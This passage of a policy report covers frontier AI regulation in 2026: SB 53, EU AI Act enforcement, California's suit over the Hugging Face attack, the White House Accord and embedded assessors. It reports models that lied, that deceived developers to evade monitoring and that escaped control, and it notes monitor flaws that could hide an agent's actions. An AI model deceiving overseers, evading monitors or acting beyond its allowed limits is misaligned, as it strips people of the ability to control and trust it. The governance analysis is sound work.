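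The company that searched hardest could report the worst figures, so an outside body would have to do the counting, or at least check that each company had searched equally hard.

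## Whether law and outside assessment close the gaps

xAI risked little more than bad publicity when it released a model in 2025 that lied more often than the company's framework allowed. California has since made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework. The European Commission can now fine developers, and outside assessors have begun to work inside some of the companies.

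### From a published framework to a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. They still choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but if they commit in their framework to running a test before release, they are legally required to run it.

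Other states are following. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has passed.

California's fine is small for companies of this size. A developer that cared only about money would break a rule whenever

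*G > q × F*

where *G* is what it gains, *q* is the chance that the state proves the violation, and *F* is the fine. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that releasing a model a month early is worth $2 billion. If *q* is one half, the fine would have to be at least $4 billion to deter the developer, which is 4,000 times California's maximum. SB 53 probably works mostly in other ways, since a proven violation would embarrass a company and help anyone who was suing it.

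The law as passed in 2025 also misses some of what worried people in 2026. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so it leaves out some models the EU's rules cover. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how the state interprets the deception clause. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

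### Why a vague framework is easy to comply with

SB 53 gives developers a reason to remove numerical limits from their frameworks. A developer that broke its own numerical limit, as xAI did, would have trouble defending itself under the law. If its framework had promised only "appropriate measures" against dishonesty, it could have released the same model and argued that it had complied.

A company can also write one document for the law and another for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has a separate compliance document too. This may be reasonable, because a company can set itself more ambitious goals if missing them is not illegal. But then the law enforces only the less ambitious document.

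Compliance audits, like those planned in Illinois, do not solve this problem. An auditor can find that a company skipped a step in its framework. But if the framework says only that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor has no basis for saying that a filter should stop 99% of attempts instead of 80%. Somebody outside the company has to set minimum requirements or judge whether the framework is good enough.

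### What the EU can demand, and what it has done

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the developer's own framework says. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they do these things. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic report on enforcement. Developers that don't sign must comply in some other way. Openly released models are not exempt from the systemic-risk rules.

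The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now request technical documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. This is far more than California's maximum but could still be less than the company would gain by releasing a model early.

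The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the European market. After the summer's break-ins, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that the Act was "fully enforced" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The second claim was an exaggeration, because the Commission had the powers but had so far only asked questions.

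The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published by Mondaq, dates them to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, says 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of questions went to companies the Commission has not named and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers can face a fine. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and by early December it did not appear to have announced any breach, fine or restriction.

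The Commission may also have too few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). However, the AI Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

The Act's reach over models that a company has not released is less clear. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that courts should interpret the definition by its purpose, because a literal reading could defeat the point of reporting. Until a court decides, developers can argue that an incident during testing does not count.

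The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those rules could have addressed some of the harms that frameworks leave out.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. News reports describe two main claims, neither under SB 53. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.

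A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. Local governments in California have sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's claim under it is largely that OpenAI misled people about how safely it worked. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

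Bonta also alleged that the attack was only one of 80 known incidents, which, according to ITPro, he described as a "loss of control". News reports do not say how serious the other incidents were. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

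OpenAI is right that it was not the only company whose models got out, and an order against OpenAI would not bind the others. But this does not rebut the charge that OpenAI ignored warnings, which its own account of the summer partly supports. The nuisance claim may be hard to win because the known damage fell mostly on one company. The deception claim looks simpler because a court can compare what OpenAI said with what it did. If the state wins that claim, other developers may say less about safety.

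The suit could be useful even if the state loses, because a court can make OpenAI hand over documents and no assessor that OpenAI invites in can do that. Bonta sent the company a subpoena in September, and his office says OpenAI still has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

Private plaintiffs are suing too. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action in which plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

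### The White House Accord

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four commitments:

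1. Technical controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as in use
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from both the team and the auditor.

These commitments address some of the areas where the frameworks scored worst in SaferAI's assessment, such as internal audit. They also apply before release, when the 2026 break-ins happened. The 2023 White House commitments did not require this kind of internal structure.

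President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign it.

The Accord had no deadlines at first. The administration and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

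| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

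Outsiders will easily see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The promise about the board is also weaker than the others, since the White House, as quoted by Reuters, said only that companies "will aim to" hold the meeting. Even so, the Accord could put outside auditors in six companies at least a year before Illinois requires any.

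### What outside assessors can see

Outside testers used to get a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It wants assessors to work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such access in September.

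OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI names four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Apollo's announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can withhold some information |
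| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much more than outsiders could see a year earlier, but still much less than an employee can. Mowshowitz notes that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and that the company limits whom they can talk to. He also says that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which matters most for a law like SB 53. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

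By December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was publicly complaining that OpenAI had treated part of one model's training as the whole scope of the work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that Meinke had misrepresented the plans for initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to say who is right. Nightingale, a safety non-profit, expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

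OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts weaken its conclusions. The rule is stricter for information from OpenAI's staff, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In an earlier pilot with this kind of access, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report,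 but only a broad summary was published.

### What would make an assessor independent

The assessors' access is better documented than their funding. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, but public accounts of the agreements include little about fees. METR has said in the past that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's rules for assessors do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

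Even an honest assessor can be less independent if the developer chose it. Suppose each auditor has an independent 30% chance of approving a borderline model. A developer that must accept the first auditor's verdict gets approval 30% of the time. If it can try three auditors and publish only the best result, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%, and with ten auditors it is 97%. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would address this by creating a system to rate evaluators and assign them to companies, and by barring evaluators from having financial ties to the developer (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*).

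An independent assessor would also need to choose its own questions, talk to any member of staff, publish its conclusions without the developer's permission and check that the developer has fixed any problems found. Trade secrets are an obstacle to some of this, but assessors could give sensitive evidence to a regulator in confidence and still publish their conclusions.

Developers also have an interest in seeing the test questions that assessors want to hide. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, has tried a method of keeping them hidden while testing Google's Gemini. Both sides approved the testing code, and then AVERI's encrypted questions and Gemini's weights went into a secure part of Google's computers, without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI graded the answers and gave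 Google a confidential report, but that no safety score was published. This kind of test makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, but it doesn't show whether the developer's staff would act on a warning.

Finally, somebody has to act on what the assessor decides. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, as it records in *Scheming research*, and Anthropic released the model anyway. An aircraft maker could not put a plane into service if the Federal Aviation Administration declined to assess it.

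### What should come next

The main proposals differ in how much they would leave to the developer.

| Proposal | Gap it would help to close | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Companies write frameworks and government verifies them | Outsiders know too little about the risks | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Amodei's five principles | Nobody can stop a dangerous model, and rivals may not hold back | Where to set the limits, and developers outside the country |
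| Self-regulation under the Accord | Weak checks inside companies | No penalties, and companies that do not sign |
| A ban on superintelligence | No fixed limit on what developers may build | Misuse of models below the limit |

The Carnegie report supports the first approach, which it calls "trust but verify". Governments may write bad rules if they act too early and may fail to prevent the harm if they wait too long. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues therefore want laws like SB 53 to produce evidence first, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims. This makes sense while nobody knows what good rules would look like. But verification can only show whether a company's claims are true, and a company could truthfully report a risk that most people would find unacceptable.

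Dario Amodei's second essay on pacing goes further, proposing five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI, and limits on capability that depend on progress in safety. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities ran too far ahead of its safeguards. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones, compared with Anthropic's own wait of 14 days.

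This proposal best fits the collective action problem, because a developer that holds back by law does not fall behind rivals under the same law. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to comply, but it already does some of what he suggests, so the rules might burden its rivals more. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

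The power to block a model also matters less if the agency can't finish its tests in time. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

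Critics of Amodei's plan want a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under a ban, regulators wouldn't have to judge each company's safeguards, but they would still need a test for whether a model is too powerful.

Others would leave more to the companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though he says other questions remain unanswered (Londoño, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The best argument for this view is that self-regulation is faster. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, while the Accord's first deadlines came about three months after it was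 signed. The Accord's success depends on companies keeping promises that nobody enforces, and Responsible Care in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent.

A common objection to strict rules is that they protect the largest companies from competition. Suppose complying with a law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. Lawmakers have tried to spare smaller companies by applying some rules only to those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that startups doubt this works. They may be right, because large developers can pass duties on to their customers. Tam advises businesses to check their contracts for such duties.

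Small developers also complain about who writes the rules. In August, the largest companies met officials at the White House to discuss how to regulate frontier models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Their complaint is a good reason to write the rules in public, but a much weaker reason not to have them. Exempting small companies also has a drawback, because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer that gives away its model weights may earn very little from a model that millions of people can use.
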